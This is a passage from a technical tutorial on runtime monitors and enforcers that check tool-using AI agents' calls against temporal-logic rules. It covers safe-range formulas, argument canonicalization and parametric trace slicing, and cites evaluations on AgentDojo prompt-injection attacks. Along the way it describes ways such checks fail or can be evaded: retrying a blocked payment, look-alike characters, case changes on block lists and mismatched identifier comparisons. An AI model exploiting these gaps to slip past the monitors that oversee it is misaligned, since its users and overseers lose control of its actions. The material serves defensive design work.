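The condition for "since" follows from the update rule, which takes rows from B and uses A only to delete some of them. For example, "(not pay($x$, $y$)) since approve($x$)" is meant to express that the agent hasn't paid $x$ since the approval. But $y$ doesn't occur in approve($x$), so after approve(ACME) the formula holds for ACME paired with every amount the agent hasn't paid. Writing "(not for some $y$, pay($x$, $y$)) since approve($x$)" removes $y$ from the free variables and expresses the intended rule.

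When MonPoly rejects a formula, it prints the offending part and lists the places where a negation with free variables may appear. Submitting the rule itself rather than its violation form can easily trigger this message, because infinitely many values obey almost any rule. The `-negate` option makes MonPoly negate the rule, as Basin and colleagues explain in their guide to the tool. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on cooperating agents, runs MonPoly with this option and treats any output as a violation.

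### Three rules about what has not happened

Suppose the first payment to any recipient needs an approval of that recipient. A tidy-minded author might begin with a helper definition, new($x$), for "not previous once, for some $z$, pay($x$, $z$)". On its own this fails the test, because the table of new recipients would contain every name the agent has not yet paid. The condition has to stand next to the payment:

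`pay(x,y) AND (NOT PREV ONCE EXISTS z. pay(x,z)) AND (NOT ONCE approve(x))`

`x` is the only free variable in both negated parts, and `pay` supplies its values. Without `PREV`, the current payment would count as an earlier one and the rule would never report anything. The running trace has no approvals, so the output at event 3 is (ACME, 80). The output is empty at events 4 and 5 because ACME is no longer new.

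That last step causes a problem for a monitor that blocks calls. If the monitor blocks event 3 but leaves the attempt in the trace, the agent can retry, and the second attempt passes as a repeat payment. To prevent this, either blocked calls must be removed from the trace, or the negated part must refer to an event that the software logs after a successful payment.

Next, consider a block list from which an administrator can later remove names. An author who thinks about when a payment is allowed will write that the recipient has never been on the list, or hasn't returned to it since a removal. The violation form is then

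`pay(x,y) AND NOT ((NOT ONCE block(x)) OR ((NOT block(x)) SINCE unblock(x)))`

VeriMon's test rejects this, because one side of the "or" is a bare negation. Moving the outer negation inward gives a formula that passes:

`pay(x,y) AND (ONCE block(x)) AND NOT ((NOT block(x)) SINCE unblock(x))`

MonPoly tries such steps automatically. It is simpler, though, to describe when a payment is forbidden:

`pay(x,y) AND ((NOT unblock(x)) SINCE block(x))`

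The stored table is now the current block list. `block` adds a name to it and `unblock` deletes one. If the log has both events for one name at the same position, the longer version of the rule allows the payment and the shorter one forbids it. The order of the two sides of `SINCE` matters, and the syntax reference in *Maris* reverses it, explaining "A since B" as B having held since A. Someone who followed that explanation would write `block(x) SINCE (NOT unblock(x))`, which the test rejects because nothing supplies `x` to the negation.

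The last example is a check before the agent closes a batch of invoices, to find out whether there is some listed supplier that it has never paid. A first attempt might be

`EXISTS s. EXISTS y. (ONCE list(s)) AND (NOT ONCE pay(s,y))`

This fails because `y` occurs only in the negated part. It would also be the wrong condition, since it is true as soon as there is any amount that a listed supplier hasn't received. The quantifier for the amount belongs inside the negation:

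`EXISTS s. (ONCE list(s)) AND (NOT ONCE EXISTS y. pay(s,y))`

Suppose the log lists ACME and Bolt before the running trace begins. After event 5, the table for "once list" contains ACME and Bolt, the table of paid suppliers contains ACME, and the difference is Bolt. `EXISTS s` then removes the only column, leaving a table that can only represent yes or no. If we drop that quantifier, the output is Bolt. If we leave out the supplier list, the rule becomes "there is someone the agent has never paid", which is always true in an infinite domain, and the test rejects it.

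### Representing infinite sets

Some infinite sets have finite descriptions, even though no finite table can list their members. The 2008 algorithm by Basin and colleagues uses automatic structures, in which every value is a string and a finite automaton represents each set of values by accepting exactly the strings in it. For pairs, the automaton reads both strings in parallel, with padding after the shorter one. The complement of such a set also has a finite automaton, so "not once confirm($x$, $y$)" is no harder than "once confirm($x$, $y$)". The method needs no safe-range test and handles every formula whose future operators have time limits. But it is slow, and in experiments by Raszyk and colleagues automatic structures performed poorly on large amounts of data. MonPoly uses only finite tables.

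DejaVu, a tool by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, gives each value a short binary code when the value first appears. It represents a set of values as a true-or-false function of the code's bits and stores that function as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another and shares repeated parts. It reserves one code, all ones, for values that haven't appeared. With three bits, ACME might be 000 and Bolt 001, while 111 stands for all unseen values. After event 2, "the user has never confirmed $x$" is false for 000 and 001 and true for the other six codes. If Crane then appears and gets 010, the diagram already has the right answer for it. One code is enough for all unseen values because a rule that only tests equality treats them all the same. Three bits leave room for seven values, so the number of bits limits how many different values a session can contain. DejaVu supports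 only past operators, but this matters little for rules that block calls. *Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language* describes a later tool, PyDejaVu, which lets rule authors combine such formulas with ordinary code.

WhyMon, a monitor by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, uses trees that branch on the value of one variable at a time. Each branch has either a finite set of values or everything outside a finite set. For "not once confirm($x$, $y$)" after event 2, the tree is:

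- if $x$ is ACME: false if $y$ is 120, true for every other $y$
- if $x$ is Bolt: false if $y$ is 80, true for every other $y$
- if $x$ is anything else: true

The trees accept formulas that fail the table test, and WhyMon can justify each verdict with a proof that a separate program checks. Allowing functions in formulas brings some restrictions back. Hublet, Lima and colleagues point out in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* that the pairs ($x$, $y$) for which an event has the argument $f(x, y)$ may form an infinite set whose complement is also infinite, and no branch of such a tree can hold a set of that kind.

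Raszyk and colleagues keep the tables and translate the query instead. Their example is a shop that considers a brand suspicious if some user gave all its products the same score. The set of such users is usually finite, but if a brand has no products, every user in the domain qualifies. The translation turns any query into two safe-range queries. One determines whether the original has a finite answer on the present data, and the other computes that answer if it does. *Making Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries Safe-Range* (Raszyk and Traytel, 2022) formalizes the translation in Isabelle, and the formalization exposed an oversight in the published algorithm. The translation covers only queries without temporal operators, so a monitor that used it would still need finite stored tables.

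Hublet and colleagues collected 39 policies on subjects such as data protection and fraud, and none was out of MonPoly's reach merely because of an infinite table. MonPoly could handle 31 of them, though some needed rewriting by hand. The other eight used functions or aggregations that the group had programmed itself. On this evidence, the safe-range restriction mostly adds work for people writing rules, though rewriting by hand can accidentally change a rule's meaning. On six fraud rules with sums and counts, MonPoly took less than half a millisecond per event on average, while EnfGuard, the group's tree-based tool, took between 5 and 54 milliseconds. EnfGuard also does more, since it corrects the system's behavior as well as checking it. Both are fast enough for an agent that makes one tool call a second.

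### From monitoring to enforcement

An enforcer intervenes to keep a rule true. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, which builds on WhyMon and divides events into those it can suppress, cause, or only observe. For an agent, a payment would be suppressable, but a user's confirmation should be observable only, because an enforcer allowed to cause confirmations could satisfy the payment rule by creating the missing one itself.

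An enforcer that can cause events can enforce some rules about the future. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot enforce the rule that every refund eventually gets a confirmation message. If the message is due within an hour, an enforcer can record each refund and send the message itself if none has gone out when the hour is nearly over. WhyEnf acts just before the clock tick at which the rule would fail. It needs a recipient for the message, so its syntax check includes a condition much like range restriction, which requires the values for which it must act to come from the formula or from events up to now. "Every refund($x$) leads to notify($x$)" passes because the refund supplies $x$. The check rejects "Notify everyone", which would require infinitely many messages.

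EnfGuard followed in 2025 and added functions, aggregation and named definitions. Functions can make an enforcer loop forever. Under the rule "if A($x$), then A($x + 1$)", each event the enforcer causes requires it to cause another. EnfGuard therefore limits which functions may compute the arguments of caused events. It supports all 39 policies in the collection, against 17 for WhyEnf, and enforced all but one fast enough for real time. In the same tests, WhyEnf gave incorrect results on two policies about phone data, although its algorithm is proven sound. VeriMon avoids this gap between proof and program because its code is generated from the Isabelle proof.

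None of these guarantees covers the link between the events and what the system does. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, treats this link as a separate task, in which developers must ensure that each action reports the right event and that the system carries out the enforcer's corrections. BPFence, the system in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), checks part of the link before the program runs. It enforces rules on system calls inside the operating system, with variables that bind values across events. Some events reach BPFence before the action happens and others only afterwards, so a type check permits an enforcement action only for rules whose violations BPFence can intercept. An agent's proposed calls likewise arrive before the tool runs, and the results arrive after. An enforcer can therefore block an email that contains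 a customer's record, but it can only report a violation when a search returns a record it should not.

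## When two argument values count as equal

The payment rule uses $x$ and $y$ in both pay($x$, $y$) and confirm($x$, $y$), so a payment needs a confirmation with equal values. To a monitor, two strings are normally equal only if they have exactly the same characters. That worked in the running trace because every event spelled ACME the same way. But a confirmation screen might show a bank account number (IBAN) in groups of four characters, while the payment tool expects it without spaces. With shortened numbers, the log would be:

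1. confirm("DE12 3456", 120)
2. pay("DE123456", 120)

An exact comparison blocks event 2, although the user agreed to this payment. A looser comparison can allow a payment the user did not agree to. Suppose the log identifies recipients by company name, and the comparison ignores the legal form at the end so that "ACME Ltd" matches "ACME". A confirmation for Bolt GmbH then allows a payment to Bolt Ltd, which may be a different company.

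The consequences depend on whether a match allows or blocks the call, as Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, points out. For the payment rule and the block list from the previous section, they are:

| Comparison | Payment rule (a match allows) | Block list (a match blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | blocks a confirmed payment | pays a blocked recipient |
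| Too loose | pays someone the user didn't confirm | refuses a recipient who isn't on the list |

So making every comparison strict is not a safe default. A per-recipient spending cap has the same weakness as the block list, because two spellings of one recipient get separate totals.

### Common cases

| Values | Same to the tool? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 120.0, "120.00" | yes, as amounts in one currency | whole cents, 12000 |
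| 120 EUR, 120 USD | no | the amount and the currency |
| IBAN with and without spaces | yes | capital letters, no spaces |
| Ana@Example.com, ana@example.com | depends on the mail server | domain in lower case, the rest unchanged |
| "acme" with a Latin or a Cyrillic "a" | no | both unchanged, with a warning |
| report.txt, /home/ana/report.txt | yes, if the current folder is /home/ana | the absolute path |
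| ACME, an account number | only if a directory links them | the account number |
| a JSON object with its keys in another order | yes | the object with sorted keys |

Turning numeric strings into numbers is harmless for amounts but not for account numbers, because "0120" would become 120 and might then match someone else's account. The recording software therefore needs a separate rule for each kind of argument. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), has separate rules for version strings, package names and web addresses, among others.

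Currencies get confused when the event is designed without a currency argument. If the log records only pay(ACME, 120), a confirmation for 120 euros also counts for a payment of 120 dollars, and comparing the recorded values cannot detect the error. Adding the currency as a third argument solves the problem.

In an e-mail address, case doesn't matter after the @. Before the @, each mail domain sets its own rules, and Thaler notes that a website can't determine whether foo@example.com and FOO@example.com belong to the same person. For a rule that requires a confirmed recipient, the safe choice is to compare the part before the @ without changing its case. On a block list, however, this would let an attacker get through by changing the case of one letter.

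The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on screen but are different characters, so an exact comparison correctly treats them as unequal. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026) specifies ways to detect such look-alikes and comes with a table that maps about 6,565 characters to what they resemble. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo explains that this table is for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. NFKC, a common normalization that replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones, maps 31 characters differently from the table. A warning about look-alikes has to come before the user confirms a payment. If the confirmation screen shows the false address, the user may approve it because it looks right, and the confirmed address will then exactly match the one paid.

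### One function, applied when the software records the event

The usual remedy is canonicalization. A function $c$ turns each value into a standard form, and the monitor compares the results exactly. It is best to apply $c$ once, when the software records the event. Then every rule works with the same values, and the monitor's joins need no changes. The function has to meet three conditions:

- It is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.
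- It is idempotent, meaning that $c(c(v)) = c(v)$.
- If $c(v) = c(w)$, the tool treats $v$ and $w$ alike.

Determinism can fail with file paths because the file that "report.txt" refers to depends on the current folder. The folder at the time of the event must therefore be part of the input. A program that converts paths later, after the agent has changed folders, can get a different file. Using a language model to standardize each value is risky for a similar reason, since it may give a different result for the same value next time.

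When two components both canonicalize a value, the function they use should be idempotent, meaning that running it again changes nothing. Web addresses write some characters as codes, such as %41 for "A" and %25 for the percent sign. A function that decodes every code turns %2541 into %41, and a second pass turns that into "A". If a confirmation goes through one pass and the call through two, equal addresses may no longer match. Worse, %2541 and %41 can refer to different files but may look the same if one is decoded more times than the other. Decoding only the characters that never need a code avoids both errors, because %41 becomes "A" and %2541 stays the same however often the function runs.

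The last condition prevents a confirmation from covering a different payee. The block list needs the converse: $c(v) = c(w)$ whenever the tool treats $v$ and $w$ alike. Someone writing both kinds of rule therefore wants $c$ to match the tool's behavior exactly, which may be impossible for values such as e-mail addresses. Thaler calls identifiers "indefinite" if they have no single agreed comparison, the standard example being human names, and advises against using them in systems that both allow and deny on a match.

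It is dangerous for the check and the tool to disagree about which values are equal, even when the check is stricter. In Thaler's example, a company issues access tokens for accounts at an outside service. The company treats alice and alice#stuff as different accounts, but the service ignores everything from the # on. A malicious employee registers alice#stuff, gets a valid token for it, and uses the token to open Alice's account.

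The tool should also receive the value that the monitor checked. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, which compares an agent's arguments with what the user authorized. Its normalization replaces look-alike characters, among other changes. Replacing them in a recipient's address is safe if the tool then gets the cleaned-up address, but if it gets the original spelling, the message goes to a different address from the one approved. IntentFlow also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the canonical call when it approves it and again just before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a gate that canonicalizes each action before any other check and requires every later permission to refer to that same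 canonical action.

A value's format should be checked after canonicalization, because NFKC can turn a harmless-looking character into an @, creating a different address. Ameur and colleagues found two comparison bugs in their own test logs. One left trailing punctuation on a web address, which can make equal addresses look different. The other compared a list as one string, so a list with an attacker's address added to it passed.

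### JSON and what its canonical form leaves open

Most tool calls arrive as JSON, a text format in which the same object can have many spellings. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define one spelling for each object so that programs can hash and sign it reliably. The scheme removes spaces between elements, sorts the keys at every level, and writes numbers and strings in the way JavaScript does. For example, it turns

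`{"to": "ACME", "amount": 120.0}`

into

`{"amount":120,"to":"ACME"}`

The scheme treats two values as equal when they differ only in the order of their keys or in how a number is written, such as 120 and 120.0. A monitor with one column per argument needs it mainly for arguments that are themselves objects, such as a delivery address. The log can then store each of these objects as a single string.

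The scheme works on JSON's own data types and ignores what a value means, so several decisions remain:

- **Numbers.** The scheme accepts only numbers that fit the usual 64-bit floating-point format. Under that format, 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992, so software that reads 16-digit account numbers as JSON numbers can merge two accounts. Rundgren and colleagues recommend strings for long numbers and also expect amounts of money to need another type, because of rounding. But as strings, "120" and "120.00" are different again.
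- **Text.** An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The scheme leaves both as they are, so two spellings of André don't match.
- **Dates and other values inside strings.** A parser that converts such strings into its own types may write them back differently. In one of the scheme's examples, the time 07:45:10Z comes back as 07:45:10.000Z and the number "055" as "55".
- **Lists.** The scheme keeps their order. If a tool ignores the order of recipients, the recorder has to sort them first.
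- **Omitted arguments.** If a payment tool assumes euros when the call names no currency, a call without a currency and a call with "EUR" do the same thing but have different canonical forms.

The recorder should therefore fill in defaults and standardize each field according to its meaning before applying the scheme to the whole object.

No such function helps with a value the agent worked out itself. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts argument values into copies of earlier text, values that match earlier text after reformatting, defaults, and values that match nothing. In its tests on FinTrace, a set of financial queries with correct and deliberately altered calls, 45% of the values that matched nothing were correct. A rule that requires an earlier copy of every value would reject all of these correct values. The payment rule can avoid this if the confirmation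 screen shows the value the agent worked out, because the user's confirmation then puts it in the log.

### Why "close enough" is not equality

The monitor could instead accept near matches, as benchmarks often do when they grade agents. The grading instructions in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents, accept numbers within 5% and treat "Las Vegas" and "Vegas" as the same.

Equality is transitive (if $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$), but near matching is not. For example, with a 5% tolerance, 104 matches 100 and 108 matches 104, but 108 does not match 100 because it is 8% larger. Near matching may not even be symmetric, since 95.2 is within 5% of 100 while 100 is slightly more than 5% above 95.2.

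Table joins rely on transitivity because they sort rows into groups with equal values and then combine the groups. Near matches don't form such groups, so the monitor has to compare each payment with every stored confirmation. They cause a worse problem for trace slicing, which splits a trace into one smaller trace per combination of values. If 100 and 108 have separate slices, an event with 104 belongs in both. If all near matches share a slice, 100, 104 and 108 end up together, and a long enough chain of near matches puts 100 and 1,000 in the same slice too.

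Canonicalization can't reproduce a near match either. If $c$ gives 100 and 104 the same result, and also 104 and 108, then it must give 100 and 108 the same result, even though they are further apart. Rounding to the nearest ten produces proper groups, but it separates 104 from 106 and puts 96 with 104. A rule that needs a tolerance should include it as a separate arithmetic condition rather than build it into the equality of variables.

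A transitive comparison can still be too loose. For grading, *UniToolCall* (2026) lowercases strings and removes punctuation, articles and spaces, so "A black cat" equals "blackcat". The same function would treat invoices INV-1-23 and INV-12-3 as equal.

For names, the software should work out which recipient is meant before it asks for confirmation. If the user asks to pay "Bolt", the software looks for possible recipients, lets the user choose if there are several, and shows the account number with the name. The confirmation and the payment then both contain that number, so exact equality is enough. The resolver in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) also starts by looking for exact matches, first with the user's own words or a trusted constant, then with earlier tool results. If the origin of an argument such as a recipient remains ambiguous, the resolver treats the value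 as untrusted.

Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of checking an argument against the user's request. One requires an exact match, and the other first uses a directory to resolve names such as "my manager". They tested both on 50 harmless tasks and 50 attacks in which the agent used a wrong value from a trusted source. Both methods blocked all the attacks, but the exact match also rejected 16 harmless tasks, 3 because of a person's name and 13 because of a server's name. With resolved names, all 50 harmless tasks ran. But the directory has to be correct; in another test, 5 of 20 harmless tasks failed because the directory gave a different web address from the one in the task.

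Directories also change. A company may give bob@example.com to a new employee after the first Bob leaves, and an old confirmation for Bob then covers the new employee too. Using a permanent account number avoids this. Alternatively, the software can tie each confirmation to the state of the data when it was given, as *LEANGUARD* (2026) does with a revision number.

### Matching the names of tools

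A general rule about deletions has to recognize deletion tools whatever they are called, such as delete_file or purge_records. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to classify tool names when they replayed recorded attacks. To test the keywords, they labeled 54 tool names by hand with classes such as "destructive" and "financial", without looking at the monitor's results. Of the 30 classes that the keywords assigned, 27 were right (a precision of 0.90), and the keywords found 27 of the 32 classes assigned by hand (a recall of 0.84).

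They then repeated the replay with four mappings from tools to classes: the keywords, the hand labels where available, a cautious version that dropped tools with more than one class, and a version that added the classes the keywords had missed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent, 69.0% to 79.9% of successful attacks set off a rule, depending on the mapping, as did 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs. On the STAC attacks, detection ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%. The hand labels raised both detection and false alarms on AgentDojo, so better labels alone did not make the rules more selective.

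The first version of the keywords had a more serious fault. The keyword "ack", meant to match "acknowledge" in the names of approval tools, also matched "slack", so 595 calls to invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack counted as approvals. Each one kept the rules from firing for the rest of its run. Another keyword, "transaction", classified get_most_recent_transactions as a financial action, although it only reads data. The researchers spelled out "acknowledge" and excluded tools that only read. Together, these corrections raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. For a single agent, the rule author can usually label the tools by hand instead of using keywords, because the list is short enough.

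## Parametric trace slicing: one small trace per combination of values

A monitor that can tell when two values are equal can also sort events by their values. Parametric trace slicing gives each combination of values its own small trace, called a slice, which contains the events about that combination with the values left out. An ordinary propositional monitor then checks each slice. This amounts to grounding the payment rule on demand. A new copy of the rule starts when its values first appear, so nobody has to write out five million copies in advance.

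*Parametric Trace Slicing and Monitoring* (Chen and Roşu, 2009) presented the first version of the method that works for any kind of rule and any trace. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2012) contains the proofs. One of their examples, that a server must authenticate each key before using it, has the same form as the payment rule but with one parameter instead of two.

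### Bindings and slices

The rule author names the parameters, here $x$ for the recipient and $y$ for the amount. A binding assigns values to all, some or none of the parameters, whereas a valuation assigns a value to every variable. The event pay(ACME, 80) carries the binding (ACME, 80). An event with recipient ACME but no amount carries (ACME, –), and an event without data carries the empty binding (–, –).

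Two bindings are compatible if they agree on every parameter that both assign. Compatible bindings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ have a combination, written $\theta \sqcup \theta'$, that assigns everything either one assigns. For example, (ACME, –) and (–, 500) combine into (ACME, 500), while (ACME, –) and (Bolt, 80) are incompatible. A binding $\theta$ contains $\theta'$, written $\theta' \sqsubseteq \theta$, if it assigns all the values that $\theta'$ does and possibly more.

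The slice of a trace $\tau$ for a binding $\theta$, written $\tau{\upharpoonright}\theta$, keeps the events whose binding is contained in $\theta$ and drops their values. The slice of the empty trace is empty, and each new event $e$ with binding $\theta'$ extends the slice or leaves it alone:

$$(\tau\, e\langle\theta'\rangle){\upharpoonright}\theta = \begin{cases} (\tau{\upharpoonright}\theta)\, e & \text{if } \theta' \sqsubseteq \theta \\ \tau{\upharpoonright}\theta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

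For the payment rule, a small automaton is enough to check a slice. It starts in the state "unconfirmed". A confirmation moves it to "confirmed", where it stays, and a payment in the state "unconfirmed" is a breach. On the running trace, the slices and states are:

| Binding | Slice | State after each event |
|---|---|---|
| (ACME, 120) | confirm, pay, pay | confirmed, confirmed, confirmed |
| (Bolt, 80) | confirm | confirmed |
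| (ACME, 80) | pay | breach |

The breach occurs at event 3, as it should. Every other pair has an empty slice, so its automaton would never leave the initial state. If a confirmation should cover only one payment, we change the automaton so that a payment leads from "confirmed" back to "unconfirmed". The slices stay the same, but the one for (ACME, 120) now ends in a breach at event 5.

Since the slices contain no data, the rule for a single slice can be written in any propositional formalism, such as LTL, a regular expression or a grammar. The rule can also return something other than yes or no. Roşu and Chen give the example of a monitor that counts successes and failures for each action and returns the success rate.

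They also warn against reading parameters as variables with "for every" in front. A parametric rule produces a separate verdict for each binding, and the meaning of the verdicts depends on the rule. If a regular expression describes forbidden behavior, a single matching slice is a violation, but if it describes correct behavior, a slice that can no longer match is a violation. The parameters always apply to the whole rule, so the method cannot put a quantifier inside a temporal operator.

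### Events that carry only some of the values

Suppose the user can drop a supplier with revoke(ACME), after which the agent may not pay ACME any amount, whatever the user confirms later. This event has a recipient but no amount. If it occurs between events 4 and 5 of the running trace, the slices become:

| Binding | Slice |
|---|---|
| (ACME, 120) | confirm, pay, revoke, pay |
| (ACME, 80) | pay, revoke |
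| (ACME, –) | revoke |
| (Bolt, 80) | confirm |

The automaton needs another state, "revoked", in which confirmations have no effect and any payment is a breach. The last payment to ACME now breaks the rule.

The revocation goes into every slice for ACME, whatever the amount, but pay(ACME, 120) doesn't go into the slice for (ACME, –), because that would mix payments of different amounts. The revocation also belongs in the slices for pairs that haven't occurred yet, such as (ACME, 500). The monitor can't create all of these because there are infinitely many, so it keeps the slice for (ACME, –) as a starting point for later ones.

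Events with missing values can also cause mistakes. For example, a rule might require a revocation to come after some confirmation of the same recipient. The slice for (ACME, 80) has a revocation and no confirmation, so the automaton would report a breach, even though the user did confirm ACME with 120. The intended rule has "for some amount" inside "once", and plain slicing cannot handle a quantifier in that position.

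### The online algorithm

The definition of a slice assumes that we already know which binding we want. During a run, the monitor has to discover the bindings as events arrive. It doesn't need to store the slices themselves, since the current state of each automaton is enough. Roşu and Chen's algorithm keeps a table from known bindings to states, which at first contains only the empty binding in the initial state. When an event with binding $\theta$ arrives, the monitor does the following:

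1. It combines $\theta$ with every compatible known binding. One of the results is always $\theta$ itself, because the empty binding is known.
2. For each result that isn't in the table yet, it finds the most informative known binding contained in that result and copies its state.
3. It advances the automata of all the results by one event and leaves the others unchanged.

Here is a short trace in which the copying matters:

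| Event | Results of step 1 | New entry, and where its state comes from | States afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm(ACME, 120) | (ACME, 120) | (ACME, 120), from (–, –) | confirmed |
| revoke(ACME) | (ACME, –), (ACME, 120) | (ACME, –), from (–, –) | both revoked |
| confirm(ACME, 500) | (ACME, 500) | (ACME, 500), from (ACME, –) | revoked |
| pay(ACME, 500) | (ACME, 500) | none | breach |

If the automaton for (ACME, 500) had started from the initial state, the third event would have moved it to "confirmed" and the payment would have passed. JavaMOP, the group's monitoring tool for Java programs, originally did no such copying. It could handle only slices whose first event carried a value for every parameter, so it could not handle a slice that begins with a revocation.

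Step 1 is slow if the monitor has to search the whole table, so a faster version of the algorithm keeps an index that lists, for each binding, the known bindings that contain it. If the new event's binding is already in the table, the monitor reads the affected automata from the index.

### Why the set of known bindings must be closed

Step 2 requires a single most informative binding to copy from. Suppose the bank can also flag an amount as suspicious, and the trace is revoke(ACME), flag(500), confirm(ACME, 500). If the table held only bindings that events have carried, it would contain (ACME, –) and (–, 500) when the confirmation arrives. Both are contained in (ACME, 500), and neither contains the other. The slice for (ACME, –) has the revocation and the slice for (–, 500) has the flag, so copying either state would lose an event.

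The algorithm prevents this by creating (ACME, 500) one event earlier. When flag(500) arrives, step 1 combines (–, 500) with (ACME, –). The new automaton starts in the state reached after the revocation and then reads the flag, so it has processed both events by the time the user confirms the pair.

In general, the table is closed under combination, meaning that if it contains some bindings that are all compatible with each other, it also contains their combination. For any binding $\theta$, the known bindings contained in $\theta$ are compatible because they all agree with $\theta$, so their combination is in the table. This combination is contained in $\theta$ and contains all the others, so it is the unique most informative known binding inside $\theta$. A finite table therefore covers infinitely many bindings, because a pair that no event has mentioned has the same slice as the most informative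 known binding inside it.

Closure also ensures that no automaton reads an event twice. A double read could happen if the monitor advanced one entry and then copied its new state to another entry that also had to read the event. Suppose step 2 copies from a known binding $\theta_1$ to a result $\theta_2$, and $\theta_1$ must also read the event, so $\theta \sqsubseteq \theta_1$. By step 1, $\theta_2$ combines $\theta$ with some known binding $\theta''$. Since $\theta_1$ is the most informative known binding in $\theta_2$, it contains $\theta''$ as well as $\theta$. It therefore contains all of $\theta_2$, so the two are equal and there is nothing to copy. The monitor can update the entries in any order, or in parallel, without first copying the table. Roşu and Chen report tables with billions of entries, which could be impractical to copy.

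The drawback is that combinations multiply. If the user revokes 50 suppliers and the bank flags 100 amounts, the table gets 5,000 pairs, even if no single event ever mentions both a recipient and an amount.

### Which formulas survive slicing

A formula of first-order temporal logic is evaluated on the whole trace, while an automaton for one binding reads only that binding's slice. The two give the same answer if the formula is sliceable. A formula is sliceable if, for any values of its free variables, adding or removing irrelevant events (those that the slice for those values leaves out) never changes whether it is true. We assume that each position of the trace has one event and that a formula is true of a trace if it is true at the first position.

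Several simple formulas fail this test on the running trace:

| Formula | Pair | Whole trace | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (if confirm($x$, $y$), then next pay($x$, $y$)) | (ACME, 120) | false | true |
| confirm($x$, $y$) | (Bolt, 80) | false | true |
| always (confirm($x$, $y$) or pay($x$, $y$)) | (ACME, 120) | false | true |
| eventually (neither confirm($x$, $y$) nor pay($x$, $y$)) | (ACME, 120) | true | false |

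In the row with "next", slicing removes the confirmation of Bolt that comes between ACME's confirmation and its payment. The formula without a temporal operator is about the first event, and slicing can change which event is first. The last two formulas are opposites, and both depend on whether the trace contains anything irrelevant.

A large fragment of formulas is guaranteed to be sliceable. It allows "$A$ until $B$" and "$A$ since $B$" if $A$ is true and $B$ is false at every irrelevant event. Irrelevant events then can't interrupt $A$ or satisfy $B$. Similarly, "always $A$" requires $A$ to be true at irrelevant events, and "eventually $B$" and "once $B$" require $B$ to be false there. These conditions apply to every temporal operator, including nested ones, and the outermost operators must look forward from the start of the trace. "And", "or" and "not" can connect the parts.

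The payment rule is in this fragment if we write it as "no payment of this pair until its confirmation, or never":

$$\big((\text{not pay}(x,y)) \text{ until confirm}(x,y)\big)\ \text{ or always not pay}(x,y)$$

At an irrelevant event, "not pay($x$, $y$)" is true and "confirm($x$, $y$)" is false, as required. The earlier version, "always (if pay($x$, $y$), then once confirm($x$, $y$))", also passes, because the "if" part is false at irrelevant events.

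Some formulas outside the fragment are still sliceable. The single-use rule contains "previous", which, like "next", usually suggests that a formula is not sliceable. But here "previous" applies to "(not pay($x$, $y$)) since confirm($x$, $y$)", and irrelevant events never change whether that is true. The result is therefore the same whether "previous" refers to the preceding event in the whole trace or in the slice.

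A slicing tool will also run a formula that isn't sliceable, but the formula then has a different meaning than it has on the whole trace. That may be the meaning its writer wants. Roşu and Chen give a rule for Java iterators, which are objects that step through a collection. The rule requires a program to check for a next element immediately before fetching it. In a slice, "immediately before" means that the check was the last event for this iterator. On the whole trace, any event for another iterator in between would cause a false alarm. For an agent, "the last thing done to this file before its deletion was a backup" has the same form.

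Rules that relate different slices are harder to check. If the amount is a parameter, pay(ACME, 80) and confirm(ACME, 120) are in different slices, so no automaton can check that a payment is at most the confirmed amount. No automaton can count the different recipients the agent has paid, either.

### JavaMOP and PyMOP

Roşu and Chen tested JavaMOP on a standard set of Java programs, using rules about collections and iterators. Most programs took less than 80% longer with monitoring. Three programs that use very many iterators slowed down much more. The worst of them creates almost a million iterators and took up to 13 times as long.

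*A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) presents PyMOP, which brings parametric trace slicing to Python. One of PyMOP's rules covers a security hole that could also occur in an agent's tools. A program checks whether the user may access a file and then opens it, but an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. The rule's parameter is the file, so checking one file and opening another is not a violation.

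The evaluation used 73 such rules, 12 of which relate several kinds of object, on 290,133 unit tests from 1,463 projects. It compared four online algorithms. B is the table algorithm described above, and C adds the index. C+ creates automata only at events that the rule's author has marked as creation events. D analyzes the rule in advance to avoid creating automata that can't lead to a verdict of interest. The running times with monitoring, as multiples of the time without it, were:

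| Algorithm | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 34.0 | 9.1 | 5,500 |
| C | 17.2 | 6.6 | 879 |
| C+ | 16.7 | 6.6 | 880 |
| D | 12.3 | 5.8 | 849 |

Only D completed all 1,463 projects within four hours and 15 GB of memory. It was the fastest in 69% of the projects, but in 59% the choice of algorithm changed the time by about two seconds at most. These multiples would be smaller for an agent, because an agent has to wait for a language model before each call, whereas half of the test suites take about a second or less without monitoring. The median project produced 2,221 events, more than most agent sessions would, so even the simpler algorithms are probably fast enough.

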